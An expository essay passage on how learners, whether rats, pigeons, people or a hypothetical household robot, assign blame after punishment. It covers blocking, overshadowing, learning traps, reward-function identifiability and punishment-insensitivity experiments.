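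Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, demonstrated overshadowing in rats. Hungry rats pressed a bar for food. Sometimes a light and a faint noise came on together for three minutes, and a shock followed. A frightened rat stops pressing, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during a signal by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. This *suppression ratio* is 0.50 if the signal has no effect and 0 if the rat stops completely. After eight shocks, the light alone gave a ratio of 0.03 and the faint noise alone gave 0.42. The rats had learned almost nothing about the noise, although other rats readily learned to fear it when it was the only signal.

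When Kamin made the shock four times as strong, the overshadowing disappeared, and rats suppressed almost totally to both the light and the faint noise. So the difference in intensity between the signals could not fully explain the overshadowing. He suggested that overshadowing happens when rats learn about one signal much sooner than the other, and that a very strong shock makes them learn about both quickly.

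The rule also has trouble explaining changes later in training. Once the features jointly predict the outcome, the error is zero, so their shares should stop changing. But Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite experiments in which overshadowing diminished with extended training. It also diminished with longer signals and with shorter gaps between trials.

### Blocking

An earlier lesson can keep the true cause from getting any blame, an effect called *blocking*. Suppose the owner used to scold the robot for touching anything on her desk, until its estimate for "on the desk" reached −1. She has since stopped minding that, but now she scolds the robot for throwing away handwritten notes from the desk. The robot predicted −1 and got −1, so the error is zero and its estimate for "handwritten" stays at 0. It would therefore throw away a handwritten letter in the hall without expecting any disapproval.

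Kamin discovered the effect with the same bar-pressing rats. He used groups of 8 to 20 animals and a louder noise, and tested each group with the light alone:

| Training before the test | Suppression ratio to the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 shocks | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 shocks, then noise and light together, 8 shocks | 0.45 |
| Noise and light together, 8 shocks, then noise alone, 16 shocks | 0.25 |
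| Noise alone, 24 shocks | 0.44 |

After eight pairings of light and shock, rats that already feared the noise were no more afraid of the light than rats that had never had any such pairings. In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin reported that tripling the pairings to 24 made no difference. When the rats had earlier received only four shocks after the noise, the blocking was partial (0.26). Earlier training on the light also blocked fear of the noise.

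Kamin concluded that an animal learns only when an outcome surprises it. When he kept the shock mild while the rats learned about the noise and then strengthened it as he added the light, they learned to fear the light (0.14). He had first guessed that the rats were too occupied with the noise to notice the light, but his own data ruled this out. Of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 suppressed less when the light first joined it and only 17 suppressed more, so the rats had detected some change.

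The Rescorla-Wagner rule expresses surprise as a number, the error. It also shows why a harsher reprimand is a poor remedy for the robot. If the owner's scolding for the notes counted as −2, the error would be −1. "Handwritten" would get some of that, but "on the desk" would get just as much, on top of the −1 it already had.

Pearce and Bouton describe a rival to the surprise explanation of blocking. In this theory, by Nicholas Mackintosh, animals pay less attention to features that predict the outcome less well than others do, and so learn little about them. Experiments support both explanations, and Pearce and Bouton think blocking probably has several causes.

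### Attempts to replicate blocking

Kamin called blocking "robust, and easily reproducible", and textbooks came to treat it as a basic fact about learning. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, then reported 15 experiments with mice and rats, none of which found a statistically significant effect. Some experiments used shocks and others used food, and they were run in laboratories in Leuven and Los Angeles. The last experiment used 60 rats, had a plan registered in advance, and followed a published procedure as closely as possible. It had an estimated chance of more than 90% of detecting an effect as large as the original one. The combined results of the experiments were about eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was.

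Maes and colleagues still think blocking is real. Some of them had found it before, and when they combined those 11 earlier results with the 15 failures, the evidence favoured blocking by more than 100 to 1. They conclude that blocking depends on conditions nobody has properly identified, and that journals have probably published successes more readily than failures.

They also criticise the comparison in many of the published successes. Kamin's main control group had received no shocks before the light and noise appeared together, whereas the blocked rats had received 16. The blocked rats might have reacted less because they were used to shocks. Kamin's third group partly answers this objection, since those rats had the same trials in the opposite order and still feared the light more than the blocked rats did (0.25 against 0.45).

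Fabian Soto offered a more specific explanation in 2018. According to the reply to him, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, he pointed out that 10 of the 15 experiments had used signals of the same kind, such as two sounds, and argued that theory already predicts no blocking in such cases. That leaves five experiments to explain, including the one with 60 rats, which combined a sound with a light. But the control rats in that experiment hardly reacted to the light either, so earlier training had little fear or expectation to block. The sound seems to have overshadowed the light in both groups.

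These doubts concern animals. A robot programmed with the Rescorla-Wagner rule will show blocking every time, because blocking follows from the arithmetic.

### Taste, illness and prior expectations

How readily a rat blames a feature for an outcome depends on what the outcome is, as well as on the feature's history and how noticeable it is, the only two factors considered so far. Garcia and Koelling (1966) showed this in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. Their rats drank flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when they licked it. Some rats then got a shock, and others became ill, for instance from X-rays. Garcia and Koelling later tested the rats on the taste and the "bright, noisy" water separately.

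Garcia (1981) summarises the result: the shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water but not the sweet water, and the ill rats did the reverse. Several journals had rejected the paper, so his group repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. The rats avoided pellets of a particular size after shock and pellets of a particular taste after illness.

If the rats had only been made ill, they might have blamed taste simply because it was more noticeable than light. But they blamed light for shock, which is hard to explain that way. In the original Rescorla-Wagner rule, the learning rate is the product of one number for the feature and another for the outcome. If taste has a higher number than light, it must get more of the blame for both illness and shock, so no choice of numbers can produce the reversal. The rule would need a separate rate for each pairing of feature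 and outcome, or estimates that start somewhere other than zero.

The original experiment did not rule out that illness could make rats wary of tastes in general, and shock could make them wary of lights and noises, without the rats having learned what came before the illness or shock. Later researchers found that this effect exists, but when they designed experiments to exclude it, rats still learned some pairings more readily than others.

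Rats evidently start with expectations about which causes go with which harms. These expectations are useful because food causes most stomach trouble, and a designer could give the robot similar ones. Suppose it learns at a rate of 0.4 for "handwritten", 0.1 for "on the desk" and 0.01 for "evening", because people rarely object to an act merely because of the hour. Even if the three features always occur together, the blame then settles at −0.78 for "handwritten", −0.20 for "on the desk" and −0.02 for "evening". If the owner actually wanted to be left alone in the evenings, the robot would be just as confident in these values, and it would be wrong. The shocked rats made this kind of mistake when they kept drinking the sweet water even though its taste had preceded every shock.

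Expectations about causes also help when feedback is delayed. Rats learn to avoid a taste even if they fall ill four to six hours later. Researchers have not found learning over such long delays in other situations. An eligibility trace that shrank by a fifth every minute would fall below 10⁻²³ of its original size after four hours, and no single rate of decay fits both this result and learning about lights and shocks. A rat that considers only food and drink as causes of illness probably has few candidates to choose from, even after several hours. A robot could similarly keep long traces for destroying things, since people often discover the damage late, and short traces for making noise.

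Some expectations come from experience. In *latent inhibition*, an animal that has often met a signal with no consequence is slower to learn about it when a shock finally follows. The same effect would help the robot, which spent hundreds of peaceful evenings near the desk before the first scolding. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot reproduce this effect as it stands. On a peaceful evening the robot predicts nothing and nothing happens, so the error is zero and the robot learns nothing. Pearce and Bouton note that Rescorla and Wagner accepted that familiarity could lower a learning rate but did not say how.

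People, too, seem to divide blame differently depending on what they are learning about. In *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall had 28 people invest money with four partners and with four slot machines that paid out at the same rates. On a scale where 1 means that a result changed only the estimate for the partner or machine involved, people scored 0.74 with partners and 0.54 with machines. The scores may differ because people expect individuals, but not slot machines, to have their own characters. People also spread the effect of losses more widely than that of gains. The sample is small, but this suggests that a reprimand may affect what people learn about things it was not aimed at.

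### Inferring a causal structure

A learner can also consider several explanations for the feedback and work out how likely each is, given everything it has seen, instead of adjusting a number for each feature.

Suppose the robot assumes that exactly one of its three features makes the owner object, and gives each a probability of one third. Three reprimands with all the features present leave these probabilities unchanged. If the owner never overlooks an offence, one quiet evening with the flyers then proves that neither the desk nor the time of day was the problem. If she overlooks one offence in five, the probability that handwriting is the cause rises to 71% after one quiet evening, 93% after two and 98% after three. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, three quiet evenings in a row would leave the estimate for "handwritten" at −0.312.

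This speed depends on assuming a single cause. If the owner might also object only to a combination, such as handwritten paper on the desk, there are seven possible explanations. An evening of silence from a perfectly attentive owner rules out three and leaves four. The robot would then register its uncertainty about whether the letter in the hall is safe to throw away, and could ask.

The two kinds of learner differ most clearly in how they treat absent features. The robot that weighs explanations becomes surer about handwriting on an evening when there is none, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not allow. Experimenters can test for this kind of learning by blocking a signal and then repeatedly presenting the first signal without a shock. An animal that reasons about causes should then start to fear the blocked signal, but Kamin's rats did not. Among the studies that Maes and colleagues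 cite, Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller (1999) reported recovery from blocking, Holland (1999) reported none, and Arcediano, Escobar and Matute (2001) found a reversal in people. Even recovery would not prove that animals reason about causes, because the comparator hypothesis also predicts it. That hypothesis holds that animals learn about both signals and compare them only when they have to respond.

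Another test is whether a learner considers how causes combine. Suppose the owner scolds the robot no more harshly when handwriting is added to the desk. If her "that was bad" is equally severe however many things the robot did wrong, this is no evidence that handwriting is harmless. A robot that weighed explanations would then leave the question open, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule would keep its estimate for handwriting at 0, the same figure it gives a feature that has proved harmless. If two offences together usually earned a harsher scolding, the unchanged scolding would be good evidence that handwriting was harmless.

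Beckers and colleagues (2006) applied this idea to rats. They first used unrelated signals to teach some rats that two causes together produce no more than one does. Maes and colleagues, who share an author with that study, report that this training reduced blocking. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict this effect, because the unrelated signals were absent during blocking. Maes and colleagues included the same kind of training in four of their 15 experiments, but blocking did not appear even in rats that had not received the training, so there was no blocking for it to reduce.

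## What repetition can and cannot separate

The robot could rule out the desk as the cause of the scolding because it once threw away printed flyers from there and its owner said nothing. Suppose instead that this never happened, and that every evening for a week the robot throws away handwritten notes from her desk and she scolds it. After seven scoldings it knows more about its offence than it did after one, but it is no closer to knowing whether she objects to the handwriting, the desk or the time of day.

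### Why more of the same reprimands don't help

The argument has three premises:

1. Feedback can favour one explanation over another only if the two predict different feedback on some occasion that the learner has met.
2. If two features have always occurred together, then every explanation that blames one of them has a twin that blames the other to the same degree, and the twins predict the same feedback on every occasion so far.
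3. Another reprimand for the same kind of act only adds another occasion on which both features are present.

So further reprimands of that kind cannot tell the learner which feature to blame, however many it gets.

The first premise follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For handwriting and the desk it gives:

odds after = odds before × P(feedback | handwriting is to blame) / P(feedback | the desk is to blame)

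If a scolding has a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, the ratio of those probabilities is 1. Each scolding multiplies the odds by this ratio, so even a thousand scoldings leave the odds unchanged.

The same thing happens to a robot that adds up a weight for each feature. Its week gives it one equation, repeated seven times: the weights for "handwritten", "on the desk" and "evening" must sum to −1. Any three numbers with that sum fit perfectly, but they can disagree about everything else:

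| Handwritten | On the desk | Evening | Notes from the desk, evening | Letter in the hall, morning | Flyer on the desk, morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A robot with the weights in the last row would predict approval for throwing away the letter. The Rescorla-Wagner rule produces the weights in the third row, which fit the week's feedback no better than those in the other rows.

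Repetition still helps rule out coincidence. If the owner scolded the robot only because of bad moods that fell at random on one evening in five, she would scold it seven evenings in a row about once in 78,000 weeks. The robot can therefore be fairly sure that something present on all those evenings contributed to the scoldings. But a bad mood that lasted all week would explain them just as well as something the robot did every evening.

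### How many contrast cases are enough

An evening when the flyers drew no reaction adds a second equation, in which the weights for "on the desk" and "evening" sum to 0. The weight for "handwritten" must then be −1, but the other two could both be 0 or could be, say, +5 and −5. A third kind of occasion, such as flyers from the desk in the morning, would determine them. In general, a learner with 20 weights needs 20 occasions, none of which it could have predicted from the others.

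The robot needs far fewer tests if it has reason to think that only one feature caused the objection. Suppose there are 20 possible features and the owner always answers correctly. The robot throws away something that has ten of them and lacks the other ten. If she objects, the cause is among the ten that were present, and if she doesn't, it is among the rest. The robot then splits the remaining features again. The number falls from 20 to 10, to 5, to at most 3, to at most 2 and then to 1, so five tests are enough. Four would not be, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 16 possibilities.

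If any subset of the 20 features could be to blame, there are 1,048,576 possibilities. Each answer can at best halve them, so the robot needs at least 20 tests. If exactly two features are to blame, there are 190 possible pairs, and the robot needs at least eight tests. If the owner's objections could follow any rule, with a separate verdict for every combination of features, the robot would have to try all 1,048,576 combinations. The robot can't determine from the week of scoldings which of these cases it is in.

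These figures also assume that the robot can choose its tests. A passive learner has to wait for contrast cases. If the notes are somewhere other than the desk on 5% of occasions, the robot will wait 20 occasions on average for the first such case. There is a 36% chance that it sees none in the first 20, and it needs 59 to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. If the notes also appear outside the evening on 5% of occasions, independently, then the robot sees handwriting without either the desk or the evening on only 1 occasion in 400 on average.

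People also make mistakes. If 10% of the owner's judgements are wrong, a contrast case that favours handwriting multiplies the odds for handwriting by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and one that favours the desk divides them by 9. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the odds reach 81 to 1 when one leads by two contrasts and 729 to 1 when it leads by three, so passing 99 to 1 takes a lead of three. Because some judgements are wrong, the robot would need a little under four contrasts on average to reach that lead. This calculation holds only if the mistakes are independent. If the owner never looks at the hall table, ten evenings of silence about it repeat the same mistake ten times.

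### The avoidance trap

The example so far assumes that the robot keeps throwing things away, but a learner that responds to scoldings will usually stop. If the robot blames the desk, it avoids the desk, so it never throws away a flyer there and never learns that its owner wouldn't mind. Nobody scolds it any more, and it may take this as confirmation, since the same thing would happen if it were right.

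Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They show that learners can come to seem averse to risk and change simply because they repeat what has worked. This aversion is common in people and organisations, and is usually attributed to character or culture. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that someone who pursues what looks good and avoids what looks bad will correct overestimates but not underestimates. He extends the theory to learners who still choose the worse-looking option, but less often.

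The effect can be strong. Suppose the robot starts tidying a shelf, and the owner thanks it 60% of the time and complains 40% of the time. The robot gives up for good as soon as complaints outnumber thanks. The chance that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, so two times in three the robot will abandon a welcome habit without discovering that it is welcome. If the percentages were reversed, the habit would be unwelcome and the robot would be certain to give it up eventually.

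If the robot waits until complaints outnumber approvals by five before giving up a habit, it abandons the welcome habit only 13% of the time. But it then continues an unwelcome one for an average of 25 occasions instead of five.

### Learning traps in people

The hot stove effect concerns one option that a learner misjudges. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied what happens when a learner also has to work out which features matter. They call a false belief that persists despite extensive experience a *learning trap*. In their experiments, people saw cartoon bees and chose whether to approach or avoid each one. Approaching a safe bee earned points, approaching a dangerous one lost points, and avoiding a bee left the score unchanged. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features.

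People who learned the bee's type after every choice readily found the rule. Many of those who learned it only when they approached a bee settled on one feature and avoided every bee that had it. The result seems solid, as FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an online record of attempts to replicate the paper, lists two successful replications. In the final test, the two groups' use of single features differed by 0.60 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.46 in a 2023 replication.

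Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, used a similar task with 456 people to test whether an early loss makes the trap worse. Their bees differed in legs, wings and body pattern, one of which was irrelevant. For one participant, the dangerous bees might be those with two legs and a dotted body. Participants gained 1 point for a safe bee and lost 3 for a dangerous one. They completed 96 learning trials, then 16 test trials without feedback. Liu and colleagues counted someone as following a rule if at least 15 of the 16 test choices fitted it.

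In one condition, people met a dangerous bee before meeting every kind of safe bee, so a single feature seemed to explain the loss. In another, people met every kind of safe bee first. The rest saw the bees in random order.

| Feedback | Early order | Correct two-feature rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every choice | Random | 72% | 5.3% | 22.7% |
| Only after approaching | Random | 48% | 21.3% | 30.7% |
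| Only after approaching | Loss seems due to one feature | 40% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| Only after approaching | All safe kinds first | 54% | 28.9% | 17.1% |

The misleading order doubled the share of people in the trap, but only when they had to approach a bee to learn about it. When people got feedback after every choice, just 8% of those given the misleading order ended up in the trap. The helpful order led more people to the correct rule than the random order did, but it also led more people to a one-feature rule.

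Someone who avoids all dotted bees never learns that the six-legged ones are safe. They miss a third of the available honey, but because they never get stung, they see no sign of a mistake. The robot could make the same mistake if its owner objected only to losing handwritten paper from her desk. It would leave everything on the desk, including the flyers she didn't mind losing.

### Skinner's pigeons

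A learner that always repeats a successful action can also miss the contrast case. In the classic example, *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed clear rituals. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

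Skinner attributed the rituals to accidental reward. A bird happens to be turning when the food arrives, so it turns more often and is more likely to be turning when food next arrives. One pigeon that hopped from side to side made more than 10,000 further responses after Skinner switched off the clock. After he extinguished the hopping a second time and restarted the clock, the bird began walking about the cage and never went back to hopping, as one would expect if the ritual were accidental.

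Later experiments make this explanation doubtful. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded what pigeons did in each second between feedings, over dozens of sessions. Just before the food came, nearly all the birds pecked at the wall with the feeder. Earlier in the interval they turned, flapped their wings or moved along the wall. These earlier activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward could hardly have produced them. The pattern also changed little when the birds had to peck to get their food.

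Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, reused Skinner's timing, giving pigeons food for five seconds every 15 seconds. Within two sessions, all four birds in the first experiment were behaving almost identically. They circled away from the feeder and then bobbed, stepped and scratched along its wall, but none pecked. If the habits had come from accidental pairings with food, they should have differed from bird to bird. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the "rituals" were probably parts of pigeons' ordinary food-searching behaviour. Reward could modify them, but only within limits.

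So the experiment supports the claim that animals mistake coincidence for cause less strongly than its fame suggests. But the logical difficulty remains however the ritual began, because a bird that turns before every meal has no way to learn that the meal would have come anyway.

Contrast cases may not be enough either if the learner's behaviour doesn't respond to them. Staddon and Simmelhag cite a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams in which a light came on shortly before food. Pigeons kept pecking at the light even when each peck switched it off and cancelled the food.

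### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Even with unlimited feedback on every possible situation in its environment, a learner might be unable to recover exactly what the person cares about. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much uncertainty remains for several kinds of feedback. It represents what the person wants as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step from one situation to the next. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same feedback, no amount of it can distinguish them, so the feedback only partially identifies the reward function.

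Suppose the owner gives the robot an exact mark for each day, equal to the sum of the rewards for its steps. This still leaves room for *potential shaping*. One chooses any number Φ for each situation, with zero for the situations in which a day can start, and changes the reward for every step:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Here γ is the discount factor, which we can again take to be practically 1. Suppose the old reward was −1 for binning the notes and 0 for everything else. Let Φ be −1 while the robot is holding the notes and 0 otherwise. The new reward is −1 for picking the notes up, 0 for binning them and +1 for putting them back. The total is still −1 for a day when the robot bins the notes and 0 for a day when it puts them back, so we cannot tell from the marks whether the owner objects to the robot touching her notes or only to its throwing them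 away.

This often doesn't matter, because potential shaping never changes which policy is best. The robot should keep the notes out of the bin either way. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of feedback identify the reward function well enough to find the best policy, as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned.

Comparisons of short pieces of behaviour could identify much more than daily marks. If the owner compares "picked up the notes" with "did nothing", she answers the question that her marks left open. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. The proof assumes that she sometimes chooses the worse option, and does so more often when the two are close in value, according to an exact formula. The frequency of her mistakes therefore shows how much more she values one option than the other. If she never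 made mistakes, her choices would reveal only the order of her preferences. The result is an upper limit on what such data could reveal, and a robot with a few dozen comparisons from a tired owner will learn far less.

A move to a new environment is much riskier. Suppose binned paper goes to a crate, where the owner can retrieve it, on half of all days and to the rubbish lorry on the rest. Some kinds of data reveal only how good or bad an action is on average. Demonstrations, for example, show the robot what the owner would do but not how she judges each result. An average of −0.5 for binning paper could mean 0 for the crate and −1 for the lorry, or −10 for the crate and +9 for the lorry. In a house where everything goes to the lorry, binning paper would be bad under the first pair of values and good under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the consequences of actions differ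 between the two environments, a reward function learned from such data could favour practically any action. The proof requires that the reward can vary with what follows an action, so it would fail if the owner cared only about the action itself.

Their partial remedy, a larger-scale version of the contrast case, is to collect data in several environments, because most kinds of feedback from a single environment are ambiguous in similar ways.

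### Why simplicity doesn't settle what a person wants

Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner knows how the person's wishes produce the feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from it.

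Scolding is behaviour too, so the same applies to the robot's owner. She may want to keep her notes and scold the robot to protect them. She may want to be rid of them but always do the opposite of what would serve her. Or she may want nothing and scold by reflex. All three explanations fit every scolding she has given. New situations don't help, because the planner in each explanation also specifies what she would do in those.

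Armstrong and Mindermann show that the perverse explanation is not much more complicated than the sensible one. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back turns a sensible explanation into its opposite, and this takes very little extra code. The reflex explanation is close to the simplest possible, since it needs only a description of the behaviour. An accurate account of what people want and where they go wrong would have to include a lot of detail about human biases, so a learner that prefers simple explanations would probably reject it.

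The last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments, and all such results depend somewhat on the programming language. Still, people commonly judge by intuition what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A robot that records a scolding as −1 makes such an assumption, namely that scolding is a sign of disapproval. No designer would leave that assumption out, so the result is less alarming in practice than in theory. But feedback alone cannot confirm the assumption, because the robot needs it to interpret the feedback.

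### Expectations, experiments and questions

Good prior expectations, like the rats' about taste and illness, can help when repetition cannot separate the possible causes. If the robot starts out 90% sure that handwriting is the problem, it will probably treat the letter in the hall correctly without any contrast case. But if that expectation is wrong, identical reprimands will never correct it. Expectations are more useful when combined with tests. If there are 20 possible causes and the robot is 90% sure of one, it can test that one first and will usually need one test instead of five.

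Deliberate experiments give the robot contrast cases it would otherwise have to wait for, and they break the avoidance trap. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022), children and adults did a task containing a learning trap. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than the adults and learned the true structure better, but this kind of exploration can mean more losses along the way.

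Whether a test is worth the risk depends on how often the knowledge will be useful. Suppose someone playing Liu and colleagues' game thinks an unfamiliar kind of bee is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Approaching it will either lose 3 points once or gain 1 point now and at every later meeting, so the test is worthwhile if the person expects to meet that kind more than three times. The participants met each combination of the two relevant features more than 20 times, so avoiding unfamiliar bees was a poor choice. If a lost letter is a thousand times as bad as a cluttered hall table, the same calculation shows that a test is worthwhile only if the robot expects more than a thousand letters, so it should leave them alone.

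Often it can choose a less harmful test. To find out whether the handwriting or the desk is to blame, it could throw away either a handwritten letter from the hall or a printed flyer from the desk. If exactly one of the two features is to blame, both tests give the same information, but losing a flyer would do less harm than losing a letter. It could also put things in a box for a week instead of in the bin, but the owner might object less to that, so the result might not apply to throwing things away.

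Some features are hard to separate by experiment. Everything handwritten on the desk may also be the only copy, so the robot can separate these two features only by doing something new, such as scanning a page first. Any test it runs after the scolding also differs from the original offence because the owner has already complained. If she is furious about the flyer, she may simply be angry that the robot has touched her desk again.

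The robot can avoid most of this by asking. With "May I throw away this flyer?" and "May I throw away this letter?", it can learn both halves of the contrast before throwing either away. Five well-chosen questions can replace five experiments, and an open question such as "What was wrong with that?" may replace all of them. The answer can also reveal a cause that was not among the 20 the robot was considering.

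Asking only helps if the owner knows the answer, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. If she says "Those were important", the robot still has to work out which other papers are important. Her answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them as much as to her scoldings, and the robot has to assume that she means roughly what she says. Questions also take up her time, and a robot that asks about every scrap of paper saves her little work. Asking makes sense when the robot's explanations point to different actions and a mistake would be hard to undo, as with the letter in the hall.

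## What people and animals learn from punishment, with and without an explanation

If the owner tells the robot that she is angry about her notes, it no longer has to work out which chore she meant. Psychologists have tested this kind of explanation on people who have failed to learn from punishment alone. Most of these people change their behaviour as soon as they hear the explanation, but a sizeable minority carry on much as before.

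### Planets and Pirates

In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues had 135 psychology students play an online game called Planets and Pirates. Two planets stayed on the screen, and each click on either had a 50% chance of earning 100 points. After two three-minute rounds, the researchers warned the players that pirates might steal from them but didn't say where the pirates came from.

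In the next three rounds, each click on one of the planets also had a 20% chance of summoning a pirate ship. The ship appeared 1.5 seconds after the click, and six seconds later it took a fifth of the player's points. Clicks on the other planet summoned a different, harmless ship equally often. About half the time when a ship appeared, the player could spend 50 points on a shield that would block an attack.

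A click on either planet earned 50 points on average. Without a shield, a click on the pirates' planet also lost the player an average of 4% of their total (20% of 20%), so players with more than 1,250 points lost more than they gained by clicking it, on average.

Only 43 of the 135 players learned to avoid the pirates' planet. The other 92 went on clicking both planets about equally and made no significant gain over the three rounds. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers recruited 245 students and kept only those who passed attention checks.

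After each round, the players rated how they felt about everything in the game and estimated how often one thing led to another. Their answers rule out several explanations. The 92 disliked the attacks as much as the 43 did, so they weren't indifferent to the loss. They liked the rewards slightly less than the 43 did, so they weren't unusually keen on points. They also knew which ship was dangerous. The 43 worked this out a little faster, but the difference disappeared after the first round with pirates.

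The two groups differed most in whether they knew which planet summoned which ship. To avoid the attacks, a player had to connect the planet to the ship and the ship to the loss. The chance of an attack after clicking a planet is

P(attack | planet) = P(pirate ship | planet) × P(attack | pirate ship) + P(other ship | planet) × P(attack | other ship)

Suppose a player knows that the pirate ship always attacks and the other ship never does, but thinks that clicking either planet summons the pirate ship 10% of the time. By this formula, both planets carry a 10% risk of attack, so the player has no reason to prefer either. The actual risks are 20% and 0%.

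Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues put each player's estimates into this formula. In both groups, the results closely matched the players' direct estimates of how often each planet led to an attack, so the 92 had reasoned consistently from a mistaken belief about the planets. Players' beliefs about which planet led to attacks also correctly predicted their group 84.7% of the time, compared with 68% for guessing that everyone belonged to the larger group.

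Players' beliefs about the pirates could have led them to avoid the pirates' planet, but avoiding it could also have led them to those beliefs, and this evidence doesn't show which came first. A player who happens to leave the planet alone for a minute will notice that the pirates stop coming. Someone who keeps alternating between the planets lacks this comparison, because they have usually clicked both shortly before an attack.

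The 92 players used shields about as often as the 43 but showed no significant preference for using them against the pirate ship, even though they knew it was the dangerous one. This is also hard to explain by a failure to connect the planet with the ship. The researchers interpret it as a second failure to learn how to control the loss.

### The same failure in rats

The game was developed from an experiment with 48 rats that two of the same researchers and three colleagues published in 2019 as *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*. The rats pressed two levers for food. About once a minute, pressing one lever also set off a ten-second warning signal, either a tone or a flashing light, that ended in a shock. The other lever set off the other signal, with no shock.

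Over six daily one-hour sessions, 15 rats cut back sharply on the lever that led to shocks. The other 33 pressed both levers only a little less than before. Yet both groups slowed down about equally whenever the warning signal came on, so the 33 were evidently afraid of the shock. The researchers had also made the shock stronger for rats that didn't slow down, and it increased more for the 33 than for the 15.

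The 33 rats behaved much like rats that receive shocks whatever they do. They had apparently learned that the signal meant danger, but not that one of the levers produced it. Rats can't report what they know, so these may have known about the lever but been unable to stop themselves from pressing it. The researchers thought this less likely because the rats readily held back during the warning signal.

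About the same share of rats (31%) and people (32%) learned to avoid the punished action. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since later experiments showed that the share depends heavily on how often punishment follows the action.

### What happened when players learned the cause

If the insensitive players lacked only knowledge, giving it to them should change their behaviour. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, tested this in three experiments with 404 players in total. After three rounds with pirates, a message told the players that their signals to one planet had been attracting pirate ships, while those to the other had attracted only friendly ones. Diagrams showed both sequences, and players had to pass a test on them before playing a final round.

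An automatic sorting method found three groups in each experiment. *Sensitive* players had learned to avoid the pirates' planet before the message. *Unaware* players started avoiding it only after the message. *Compulsive* players never avoided it much. The researchers use "compulsive" only to describe what these players did, without assuming a reason for it.

| What varied between players | Sensitive | Unaware | Compulsive |
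|---|---|---|---|
| Time between click and ship | 34 | 92 | 41 |
| Chance of a ship | 37 | 60 | 46 |
| Chance of a ship, with the average cost held equal | 33 | 39 | 22 |

Of the 300 players who had not learned from the attacks, 191 (64%) changed their behaviour after a single message. From then on they avoided the pirates' planet as well as the sensitive players did. This is good evidence that a mistaken belief had kept them from doing so earlier. All the players received the message, so we can't tell how many would have worked out the answer in a fourth round without it. But the unaware players had made almost no progress in three rounds, so the message very probably caused the change.

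The compulsive players had read the same message and passed the same test, yet after the final round they still blamed the harmless planet for attacks more than the other players did. Many of those who did correct their beliefs kept clicking much as before.

In the round before the message, the compulsive players had gained 272 points on average, while the unaware players had lost 315. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest that compulsive players may have stuck with a strategy that seemed to work, without considering how much more they could have earned. They may also have discounted a message that contradicted what they already believed. The rules may have contributed, because an attack took a share of the player's points, so players with few points lost little. But the difference in points accounted for only about 5% of the variation between the two groups, and nothing else the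 researchers had measured before the message helped predict who would ignore it.

### Rare punishment

In the second of these experiments, each click on the pirates' planet had a 40% chance of summoning a ship for some players, and a 20% or 10% chance for others. Players avoided the planet much more when attacks were common. According to UNSW, where most of the researchers work, about 40% of players in the 40% group came to avoid the planet altogether, compared with about 10% in the 10% group.

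The players who met pirates most often also had the most to gain by avoiding them. With each click on the pirates' planet, players lost an average of 8%, 4% or 2% of their points, depending on how often pirates attacked. The third experiment removed this difference by giving one group a 10% chance of losing 40% of their points and the other a 40% chance of losing 10%, so the average loss was 4% for both.

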